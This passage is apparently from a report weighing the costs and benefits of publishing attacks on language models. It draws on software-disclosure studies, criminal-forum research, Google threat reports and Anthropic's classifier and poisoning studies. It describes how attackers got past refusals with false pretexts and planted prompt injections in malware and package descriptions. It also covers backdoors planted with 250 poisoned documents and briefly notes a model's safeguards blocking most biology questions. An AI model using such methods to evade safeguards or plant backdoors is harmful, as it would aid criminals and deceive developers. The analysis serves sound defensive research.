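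Attackers would gain little from studying patches if everyone installed them on the day of release. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research that found a large share of users had not taken adequate precautions even weeks after a warning. Part of the reason, according to Bilge and Dumitras, was that a typical Windows user at the time had to deal with 14 separate update mechanisms. They also cite a study suggesting that more than 10% of security patches had bugs of their own, which gave cautious administrators a reason to wait. At the end of their own study, 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to the flaws in their sample were still detecting attacks, in some cases more than three years after disclosure.

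Delay in installing patches therefore weakens coordinated disclosure as well. Even when a vendor has had months to prepare a patch, attackers can study it once it is released and may exploit the flaw before users install it. Waiting for a fix before publishing ensures that users can patch when the flaw becomes public, but many won't have done so yet. Releasing the patch is still worthwhile, because without it every affected computer would stay vulnerable, including to attackers who already knew about the flaw.

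Attackers also respond when they expect a flaw to be disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras describe the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA, in which attackers used a secret flaw in Adobe's Flash player. In the two weeks before the flaw became public, someone sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations, apparently to use it as much as possible while it still worked. Some attacks around a disclosure would therefore have happened later anyway, so counting attacks over a short period makes publication look more harmful than it is.

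### How often others find the same flaw

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) presented the strongest challenge to the whole practice. In an email discussion of the paper, Rescorla gave roughly this core argument. If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect any break-ins from it, because attackers must first find it themselves or learn of it from a researcher's disclosure. Looking for flaws is therefore worthwhile only if attackers would have found many of the same ones, or if the repairs use up the supply of flaws.

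Rescorla fitted standard models of software reliability to flaw reports for four operating systems to see whether the supply of flaws was shrinking. He found no convincing evidence that people were discovering fewer flaws over time in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Reports did decline for Red Hat Linux 6.2, but other factors might explain that. He could not rule out that people find flaws at a constant rate for years, in which case each repair removes only a tiny part of a large supply.

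The test had a weakness that favours the sceptical conclusion. The rate of reports depends on how many people are looking and how skilled they are, so a growing number of searchers could keep it steady even while flaws were running out. Later research on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security a high priority, found that reports of flaws in its older code did decline. Bilge and Dumitras cite this research as evidence that disclosure improves security, but it is weaker evidence about products whose makers care less about security or keep adding new code. One of Rescorla's correspondents also objected in the email discussion that the benefit of finding flaws comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and develops general solutions. A count of the remaining flaws in old products would not measure that benefit.

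Another correspondent said that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the rate of independent rediscovery was an open question and had been studied too little. Two groups studied it in 2017 and reached different answers.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart analysed about 200 secret flaws from a private stockpile. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found about 5.7% of them per year. Ablon and Bogart concluded that disclosing such a flaw may protect people only modestly, and that keeping it secret may be reasonable for an organisation that wants to use flaws as well as defend against them. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) instead estimated that at least two people independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. For Android flaws,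 the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, which gave the higher estimate, says the studies address slightly different questions. RAND started with flaws that somebody had kept secret and looked for them in public records. That method misses anyone who finds the same flaw and also keeps quiet, so 5.7% is better treated as a minimum. A professional stockpile may also contain unusually obscure flaws, whereas many people search popular products such as Android at the same time, often with similar methods, and are more likely to find the same flaws. The length of time also matters, as the conference slides *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* point out. If RAND's rate held steady, outsiders would find about a quarter of the stockpile within five years.

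Even the higher estimate means that in most cases nobody else is known to have found the flaw within a year. This supports Rescorla against the common assumption that attackers will soon find any flaw that a researcher has found. But a few rediscoveries can do a lot of damage. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* combined its rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency holds, and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government keeps secret may account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That figure depends on an estimate that is hard to check, because the agency's stockpile is secret.

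### How much time defenders have

Bilge and Dumitras found that 42% of the flaws attackers first exploited after disclosure came under attack within 30 days. This figure excludes the many flaws that nobody ever exploited. It is also not comparable with the honeypot averages of 40 and 16 days, or with Rapid7's averages for 2020 and 2021, so these numbers cannot establish a trend.

All of them predate today's AI tools, so they cannot show how much AI has shortened the interval. Attackers were already automating part of the work earlier. Bilge and Dumitras cite a 2008 paper on programs that generate exploits from patches. AI tools can speed up the same step, from reading a patch to having a working attack, so it is no longer safe to count on having 16 or 40 days. They can also help vendors write patches faster, but a patch protects users only once they install it.

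### When openness helped

The studies point in different directions partly because they measure different parts of the process.

| Study | What it compared | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | Attacks before and after disclosure | Many more attacks after disclosure; size uncertain |
| Arora and colleagues (2006) | Attacks on secret, published and patched flaws | Somewhat more attacks after publication; effect of patches unclear |
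| Arora and colleagues (2010) | Patch release with and without disclosure | Faster patches after disclosure |
| *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* | Immediate and coordinated disclosure | Earlier and wider attacks, similar total, earlier end |
| Rescorla | Rate of flaw reports over time | Little sign that finding flaws uses them up |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret flaws that outsiders later found | Secrets last for years |
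| *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* | Flaws that several people found | Secrets often leak within a year |

None of these studies varied only the quality of the patch, so they did not directly test when openness helps. But their results suggest that whether it helps depends heavily on the patch, and that publishing a flaw is most likely to reduce harm when the patch is complete, takes little work and spreads quickly.

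Disclosure can more than double the chance of a patch, but only where the vendor is able to write one and can afford to. In the honeypot sample, 77 of the 328 flaws never received a patch. Attackers targeted 24% of these, compared with 9% of the patched flaws. Other differences between the flaws may partly explain the gap, but it is in the direction one would expect if patches discourage attackers.

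The patch also has to remove the flaw completely. If it blocks only one way of exploiting the flaw, attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw and find another way to exploit it. The patch should not break anything else, because users who expect trouble from a patch will put off installing it.

Finally, the patch has to reach most users before attackers can exploit what it reveals. For programs on millions of separate computers, this depends on whether the vendor offers automatic updates and whether users leave them on. Arora and colleagues noted that many vendors had introduced automatic updates by 2006. The share of copies still unpatched when the first working exploit appears matters more than the date the vendor released the patch.

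## What attackers already know and what they take from research

Attacks on a software flaw usually increase once the flaw is public, but this may not be true of flaws in language models. A published jailbreak adds harm only if criminals hear of it, can use it and couldn't have got the same help from a model another way. Most of the evidence comes from academics who read criminal forums and from companies that watch for misuse of their own models.

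### What criminals write about jailbreaks

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied how members of underground forums discuss AI. They used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages, which spans over 15 years. They searched for AI terms in threads started since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and found 97,895 threads up to December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and analysed 3,203 by hand. One member of the team read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later added a smaller sample that runs to July 2026.

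Interest in jailbroken models was strong. Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of their safeguards and often retrained for crime. But most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. People who had tried the tools complained that they produced no usable code without a lot of expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned from these tools or used them to build anything that worked.

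The apparent developers of one much-publicised service took a similar view in 2024, after it had left the market. They wrote that it was only a chatbot without restrictions, built on a model that anyone could use. They also said people could get equal or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak, which would mean their customers had paid for something they could have had for free.

Forum members then turned to jailbreaking the mainstream chatbots. This worked at first, but after late 2024 they grew frustrated because jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Many began sharing old jailbreaks for open-weight models. Those jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates a copy that someone has already downloaded, but the models were slower and less capable than the mainstream ones and needed expensive hardware. In 2026, jailbreaks for the mainstream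 models were still in demand and had become more elaborate. They were scarce, but one member claimed that spring to have one that worked for most requests.

Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, call this compelling evidence that safeguards make large-scale criminal use harder for beginners. The evidence is good, but complaints are an imperfect measure. People whose jailbreaks fail have good reason to ask for new ones, but wide use of a working jailbreak may lead the developer to block it, so anyone who has one has a reason to keep quiet.

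The conclusion that beginners gained little rests on the researchers' own reading of the threads, which is stronger evidence than the thread counts. The sorting software assigned at most 100 threads a month to AI topics, but this may be an undercount. When the team checked the software against forum sections devoted to AI, it had failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic. The team also used a language model to find threads in which people said AI had helped them past an obstacle. About 80% of the threads it picked had something to do with AI, but it almost always put them in the wrong category.

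Criminals who struggle to find a working jailbreak would gain more from a paper that contained one, but they would have little time to use it if the developer blocked it within a week. Hughes and colleagues did not trace jailbreaks to their origins, so their study cannot show how many began in research.

### Criminals adapt more than they invent

According to earlier research that Hughes and colleagues cite, new kinds of vulnerability and new ways to exploit them come mostly from academics, security companies and government agencies, and rarely, if ever, from the criminal underground. Criminals lack the money, equipment and research skills to discover them, but are much better at adapting mature technology and building a business around it.

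If criminals on forums seldom invent attacks, a paper could be the only way they learn of one that takes real research to discover. This would weaken a common defence of publishing, that criminals would have found the attack anyway.

The same lack of skill limits what they can do with the paper. Most cybercrime runs on old scripts and other ready-made material, and Hughes and colleagues found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting on the forums. They consider laboratory jailbreaks a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, and compare them to Rowhammer, a highly complex attack on computer memory that criminals have largely ignored. An attack that works in a well-equipped laboratory can still take a criminal more effort than an old script that does the job.

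Criminals can benefit from a paper they don't understand, because cybercrime has become a service industry in which a skilled minority builds tools and customers pay to use them. Whether one competent seller can turn a paper into a product matters much more than how much of it the average forum member can absorb. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 212 criminal services built on language models, which found that they relied on just eight underlying services. In a market that concentrated, a few ways round a model's safeguards could supply many customers.

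Hughes and colleagues would expect any reliable method for using AI in technical crime to lead to tools, guides or services on the forums. They saw no serious malware for sale that incorporated a language model, but they did see people selling fake nude pictures of real women, which one seller offered in 2023 for a dollar each. They suggest tracking the price of such pictures to measure how well safeguards work. Researchers could also use these prices to study the effects of publishing attacks, since a useful new jailbreak should make the pictures cheaper.

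Hughes and colleagues' argument from the missing market has become weaker since their data ended in July 2026. They had found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run criminal operations up to the end of 2025, and in 2026 mainly talk of using them for dull administrative work. In October 2026, Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, described the security company Bitsight's findings about an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. The tool ran on stolen API keys, the codes that give a program paid access to a model. Bitsight also found that forum talk about AI agents had risen by 67%.

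### Google's reports, from copied prompts to agents

Google's Threat Intelligence Group tracks criminals and state-backed hackers through their use of Google's Gemini models and through break-ins that Google's investigators are called in to examine. In January 2025, Google reported that attackers had copied publicly available jailbreak prompts and had little success with them. This is fairly direct evidence that attackers try published jailbreaks, although the prompts could as easily have come from social media as from a paper.

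By November 2025, some attackers had found that a false pretext worked better. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini for help exploiting a compromised system, which it refused. The hacker then claimed to be in a security competition, got useful information and reused the story in other parts of the campaign. An Iranian state-backed group posed as students or as people writing a paper. Google closed the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen the models' safeguards.

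The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that in 2025 Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models, the most capable ones available, by the state-backed groups and propaganda operations it tracks. The finding doesn't cover ordinary criminals, some of whom had got several popular chatbots to produce convincing instructions that led readers to install malware. "Direct attack" also doesn't seem to include lying to a model, because the same edition describes a Chinese state-backed group that posed as a security researcher.

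Google saw private companies and researchers from around the world try to extract the abilities of its models to copy them. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts. This threatens the developer's business more than it threatens the public, but it shows that the people with the skill and motive to probe a model systematically are not always criminals.

After the February finding, attackers began to target the software around frontier models, according to the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google still believed that nobody had made a breakthrough against the core security of the models themselves. In March, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to models from different providers. The group stole passwords and access codes from the affected systems and made money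 from these credentials through partnerships with extortion gangs.

The May edition also reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. It let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once, and Google thinks finding the exploit may have prevented that. The case concerns AI as a tool for attacking other software, so it does not show that research on attacking models helped anyone.

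The change was clearer by September. CyberInsider reported that Google had found a criminal who used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. The agents handled errors on their own and collected thousands of login credentials. Google's analysts stressed that the techniques were old, but that the speed and independence with which the agents combined them were new. The analysts had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous system that both discovered zero-days and exploited them against real targets.

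Criminals were also attacking models themselves by then, using prompt injections in real operations. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that TeamPCP's malware contained malicious prompts that secretly made AI systems carry out commands. The group had also tampered with the descriptions of open-source software so that AI assistants would recommend malicious packages to programmers.

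The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems made up of several agents. This could make a good jailbreak more valuable, because a model can refuse at any step of a long operation and the attacker needs a method that works throughout. But each step may look innocent enough that no jailbreak is necessary.

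Google scanned the public web for prompt injections and found that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These showed little sophistication, and evidently most used methods far simpler than those in the research literature. A scan of public pages cannot detect instructions hidden in emails or private documents, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to put them.

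### Getting help without a published jailbreak

A false pretext is a jailbreak, but attackers can make one up without reading any research. Some forum members described jailbreaking as just another form of social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away), which many of them already practise. Developers will also struggle to block pretexts completely. Google acknowledged that the hacker's questions would have been harmless from a real contestant, so a model that refused them all would also turn away honest students and security staff.

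Attackers often don't need a pretext. Google examined a malware family called HONESTCUE that requests code from Gemini while it runs. The requests don't mention a crime, and Google thought a model would be unlikely to flag them as malicious without knowing what the code was for. Hughes and colleagues found that experienced criminals used chatbots mainly for ordinary programming, which a model has no reason to refuse.

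Attackers can also use open-weight models, which they can run privately without an account that the developer could close. In 2025, a Russian state-backed group used malware against Ukraine that got its commands from an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Google called it the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. According to ITPro, a China-linked group that broke into US medical facilities later ran its own model inside hijacked cloud accounts. Hughes and colleagues also cite research showing that people who produce sexual abuse images of children retrain open models to get around their restrictions. Anyone who can do that doesn't need a published jailbreak. The lower quality of open-weight models has so far limited their usefulness to attackers, but this matters less as the models improve.

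Stolen or resold access doesn't replace jailbreaks, though it is often listed with these alternatives. A stolen account lets a criminal use a powerful model at someone else's expense, but the model still refuses what it would refuse the account's rightful owner. Stolen access does make jailbreaks easier to find and use, because the criminal can keep trying until something works and move to another account if the developer closes the first.

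The sellers of Xanthorox, a criminal service, advertised it as a custom model that ran on their own machines. Google found that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, with their safeguards bypassed. The service therefore depended on both access to other companies' models and ways to get around their refusals.

There is now a substantial trade in such access. Google found Chinese state-linked groups using publicly available software that opens premium accounts automatically or pools many accounts behind one connection. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reported that victims of stolen access can face fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warned that a business could run up a $100,000 bill within minutes. SecurityBrief reported an intrusion in which the attacker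 got in with a leaked access code, switched on AI services in the victim's cloud account and requested more computing power to keep them running.

Someone who wants a phishing email or generic code can often get it through a pretext, a harmless-looking request or an open-weight model, so a typical published jailbreak is less valuable to them. Pretexts and harmless-looking requests may not work for an attacker who wants the best available model to help repeatedly with something plainly harmful, and an open-weight model may not be good enough. A reliable published method would be most useful to that attacker.

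These alternatives are also substitutes only for jailbreaks. A criminal who wants to take over somebody else's AI assistant gains nothing by running a private model or buying a stolen account, because the attack has to work on the victim's own system. The same is true of planting a backdoor in a company's model or recovering the private text the model was trained on. The argument that attackers have easier options therefore hardly applies to research on prompt injection, backdoors or data reconstruction.

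### Published work in attackers' hands

The clearest cases of attackers using published work involve tools and data. Google found a suspected Chinese state-linked group using Hexstrike and Strix, which automate security testing, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. It also saw attackers experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 vulnerability reports, packaged for an AI coding assistant to help its model find new flaws. WooYun, a Chinese platform that rewarded people for reporting flaws so they could be fixed, gathered the reports between 2010 and 2016.

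Attackers also use models to understand what others have published. A group that Google believes to be the Chinese state-backed APT41 repeatedly gave Gemini the documentation of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples. APT45, which Google links to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether published demonstrations of them worked. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

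Attackers are no longer limited to research they understand themselves, because a language model can explain a paper, rebuild missing code and debug it. Withholding code may therefore delay attackers less than it once did, although it still leaves them with work to do. Defenders can use models in the same way, so the change does not by itself favour either side.

AI agents can now devise attacks on language models, and they reportedly do it better when they can build on published methods. A paper could therefore help an attacker who never reads it, if the attacker's agent uses it as a starting point.

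None of the tools or data that Google describes came with a paper on how to attack a language model. The nearest case is FRUITSHELL, a publicly available program that gives an attacker control of a compromised computer. It contains text meant to mislead security scanners that use language models, and Google had seen attackers use it in real operations by November 2025. Criminals therefore adopted an attack on models once it was built into a working tool, but this case doesn't show where the programmer got the idea.

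It would be hard to prove that a criminal used a particular academic attack. Investigators can identify a tool on a victim's computer by its name and code, but an idea from a paper leaves no such trace once someone has reworded it, posted it on a forum and passed it on. The documented cases are therefore bound to include more reused code than reused ideas, and they probably understate what attackers learn from papers.

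### What forums and developers cannot see

A developer can read the prompts that people send to its own service, but not those they send to a competitor or to a model on their own machine. Google, for example, did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini for the zero-day exploit in the May report. It inferred that they had used some AI model from the style of the code, which was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. But it could not tell what they had asked the model or whether they had needed a jailbreak.

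Even on its own service, a developer is more likely to notice careless attackers. The Iranian group that posed as students revealed itself by asking Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. A more careful group with a working jailbreak might never have appeared in Google's report.

Google's interests also conflict. It makes Gemini, so it benefits when readers believe that frontier models resist attack. But it also sells protection against hackers, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) introduced the November findings alongside its own defence product. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend. Google's detailed accounts of particular cases are more useful than its general statements about how dangerous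 the situation has become.

The evidence from forums has a different gap, because Hughes and colleagues studied communities that anyone can join, which excludes invitation-only groups and larger criminal organisations. Some discussion may also have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord. They argue that a useful method would have produced a visible market. This is persuasive for anything that sellers can offer to many customers, but much less so for a jailbreak that loses its value when too many people use it, or a prompt injection written for one company.

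Forum posts and developers' records both miss many skilled groups, because these groups share little in public and run their own models. They are the most likely to understand a difficult paper, but neither source can show how often they learn an attack from one.

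## What defenders and the public gain

When someone publishes a software flaw, most of the benefit comes from the patch that follows. Language models often have no equivalent of a patch, because a developer can make a weakness harder to exploit but can seldom remove it. If an attack paper protects people at all, it therefore has to do so less directly.

### Why a model flaw often has no patch

Developers can't fix a language model by rewriting a faulty line of code, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together. The model picks up dangerous knowledge along with everything else in its first round of training, on an enormous body of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. Javier Rando, who studies the security of machine learning, described these refusals in a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts as a security feature added to a model that still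 has the knowledge and can use it. Developers can train the model to refuse a particular jailbreak, but the underlying weakness remains, and a slightly different attack may get through.

Training a new model is rarely a practical way to fix a weakness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that a single training run can cost millions of dollars and that a replacement trained the same way would probably have the same weakness. They also doubt that dangerous knowledge can be removed from a finished model, because knowledge of biological weapons overlaps with ordinary biology, and a model that no longer produces a piece of information may still contain it.

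Open-weight models are even harder to protect because the developer cannot update or filter the copies people already have. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

Fixing a model flaw mostly means making it slower and more expensive to exploit. According to Davies, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UK Tech News (2025) reported a roughly 40-fold increase in the time the institute's testers needed, but they still found a way round every system they tested. Getting help with biological misuse took them 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes.

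More capable models were hardly more resistant to attacks, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies concluded that the gains in resistance came from engineering effort. Attack research can show developers where to direct that effort.

### Whether another jailbreak paper helps

Rando argues that most new jailbreak papers no longer do this. He compares the field to ImageNet, a contest in which teams competed for higher scores at recognising images. His test is whether a project will find a new vulnerability that explains how the security of models fails, or only a better attack on a known one. Breaking a defence that others believe robust would pass, as would finding a new kind of failure in AI agents. Raising the success rate of a known method by 5% on models already vulnerable to it would not. Rando notes that researchers still test models with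 GCG, an early automated attack, rather than with its slightly better successors.

Comparing what attackers and defenders gain strengthens Rando's case. A developer learns little from a small variation on a known jailbreak, but the variation may work briefly, and members of criminal forums complain that they cannot find working jailbreaks. The papers he considers least useful to science may therefore also be the least useful for security. They probably do little harm, though, because developers tend to block published jailbreaks quickly.

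Rando records several replies from colleagues. One is that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help. He accepts this but still thinks researchers should ask themselves whether their work matters. Another is that incremental projects draw people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would prefer newcomers to learn on more promising problems. This seems right where publication carries a risk, since a student can learn as much by testing a new defence as by publishing another jailbreak.

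The third reply is that deployed systems are becoming more robust, which the British figures support. Rando doesn't dispute the trend, but he attributes most of it to closed systems with many hidden components. These components protect users but make it harder for outsiders to learn why an attack fails. He also distinguishes typical attacks from the worst case, because a system that stops nearly everyone may still fail against the one person who matters most.

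Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic about the whole field. Researchers have spent a decade on a much simpler problem, in which an attacker may change an image only slightly to make a model misclassify it, and have still not solved it. With language models, they argue, the problems have become harder in three respects:

- **Defining them.** A wrong label on an image is easy to recognise, but no formal definition says when an answer is harmful. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may type.
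- **Solving them.** Human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did when the paper appeared, so developers could not simply generate the worst attacks and train against them. Most defences rest on known attacks or on filters, and nobody can prove how much they will stop.
- **Evaluating them.** Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. A defence that contains a similar judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the two make the same mistakes. Companies also change their models without notice, so other teams cannot repeat the experiment.

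Some automated judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Published success rates may therefore exaggerate both what attackers gain and what defenders need to fix.

Rando and colleagues also give the opposing view that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy examples to real security. They want attack research to continue, but they want researchers to state in each paper whether it is meant to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge it accordingly.

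### Filters trained on known attacks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed results for a defence that depends on attack research. The defence uses classifiers, separate models that read a user's requests and the main model's answers and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The team rewrote some examples in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a language model produce new attacks for training from descriptions of known techniques.

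This gives published jailbreaks a clear defensive use, but it also supports Rando's criticism, because a developer that can generate variations automatically has little need for papers that each add another. A description of a new kind of attack is much more useful to the developer.

Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack a prototype. According to Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. The researchers did find a bug in the surrounding software, which could keep sending text for a short while after a classifier was triggered. A programmer can fix an ordinary bug like this, unlike a weakness in the model.

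The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the model protected by the classifiers. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

A 4.4% success rate per attempt can still give a patient attacker a good chance of succeeding. If 50 attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.956⁵⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can investigate an account that keeps setting off the classifiers. Still, in a public trial in February 2025, the system held for five days before four entrants got answers to all eight questions, one of whom used a universal jailbreak.

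Further testing showed that attackers could get some requests past the classifier that read questions and disguise some answers from the one that read answers. So in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one classifier read both together. To save money, they later added a cheap first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, this check reads the main model's internal activity. Testers attacked each design, and the team counted a flaw as serious if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

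| Design | Test queries | Serious flaws | Ordinary traffic refused | Extra computing (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check added | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| First check reads internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is very large, but the other gains are less certain than they look. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the old design's rate, so the difference could partly be luck. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000, less than half the old rate, which is firmer evidence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% fall in refusals by comparing the final version with the 0.38% rate in the original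 study. Compared with the old design in the same table, the fall is about 32%. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though only with great effort and automated tools.

A successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of the questions on a difficult science test, but only 32% under one attack that got past the old classifiers and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

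These results show that attacking a defence helps to improve it. They are weaker evidence for publishing attacks, because most of the testers were paid participants or company staff, who could report their findings privately. However, the work began with known techniques from published research.

The classifiers for Fable 5, a more powerful model that Anthropic released in June 2026, provide a more direct example. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers it instead. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without those techniques. The published attacks gave the partner a ready-made way to test the model and were of little use to attackers against it. A reward programme produced no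 universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

This protection makes the model less useful to ordinary users. The weaker model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but biologists were affected much more because Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut these interventions by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

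The public gains access to a model that would otherwise have been kept from most people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the cybersecurity and biology safeguards with making the November successor available to all users. But nearly all of these results come from the company that sells the models, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

### Why it helps to know that a defence fails

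In late 2025, researchers found that many published defences failed against attackers who had adapted to them. This kind of result protects people who would otherwise have relied on those defences, even though it does not fix the defences themselves.

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to read customers' emails and make payments. It buys a filter that blocked every prompt injection in a published test, so it lets the assistant pay bills without human approval. If all the attacks in the test were older than the filter, the test is weak evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who has studied it. A paper that breaks the filter shows the bank that it was less safe than it thought, and gives it a reason to have an employee approve each payment, even though this is less convenient.

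The same paper can help criminals if other firms already depend on the filter and cannot replace it quickly. Research helps the public most, relative to attackers, when it breaks a defence before many people have adopted it, because attackers then have few targets and buyers can still choose something else.

### The decision to publish the poisoning study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study that made poisoning, an attack that adds harmful documents to a model's training data, look easier than people had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how many of these documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor.

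Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The largest model in the study learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length the team used. The team found that 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the training text, were enough.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers chose a harmless backdoor that only made a model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. In separate experiments, they planted a backdoor in already trained models that made them comply with harmful requests.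 Its success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

The team acknowledged that publishing could encourage attackers, but judged that it would help defenders more, partly because the attacker has to move first. A developer who takes the danger seriously has an advantage because they can inspect the data before training and the model afterwards.

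Moving second helps a defender only if the defender can find the poison. Finding 250 documents in such a large collection is much harder than finding 155,000, and ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. The study lists filtering and backdoor detection as subjects for future research and does not show that either would work at this scale. The study also came too late for models that had already been trained.

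Anthropic also argued in its announcement that attackers gain little from the number. It said their main difficulty is getting any chosen document into a developer's training data, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make it longer. This is plausible for attackers who have no access. But Anthropic also described the vulnerability in the announcement as far more accessible than people had believed, because writing 250 documents is trivial compared with writing millions. An attacker who had given up because the task seemed impossibly large learns something useful from that. The study also did not test whether one long page would work as well as many separate documents.

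The third reason was that attackers face further obstacles, particularly the additional training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors would survive this training, and they found that more training on clean text gradually weakened one of them. But they describe earlier research on whether backdoors survive as inconclusive, so defenders cannot count on safety training to remove them, though it may.

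The decision to publish still looks sound, mostly because of what the team chose to release. The basic attack was already in the literature, the demonstration was harmless, and the researchers withheld the code and data. The new information mainly corrected a mistaken belief that was more dangerous for defenders than for attackers. A developer who thought poisoning required 0.1% of the data could have dismissed it as impractical and never looked for it. Anthropic already knew the result, so publication mattered most for other developers.

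Rando was a lead author of the study, which passes his own test reasonably well. It used a known attack to show that researchers had been measuring the danger in the wrong way, rather than to report a higher score. The team's conclusion that publication favours defenders is still a forecast. Evidence that developers changed how they screen their data because of the study would support it better.

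### Knowledge that helps without a fix

People can benefit from knowing about a weakness even when no one can fix it. Buyers can choose another model or limit what they use the affected one for. Davies's figures would help them decide, because protection varies widely between models and between subjects.
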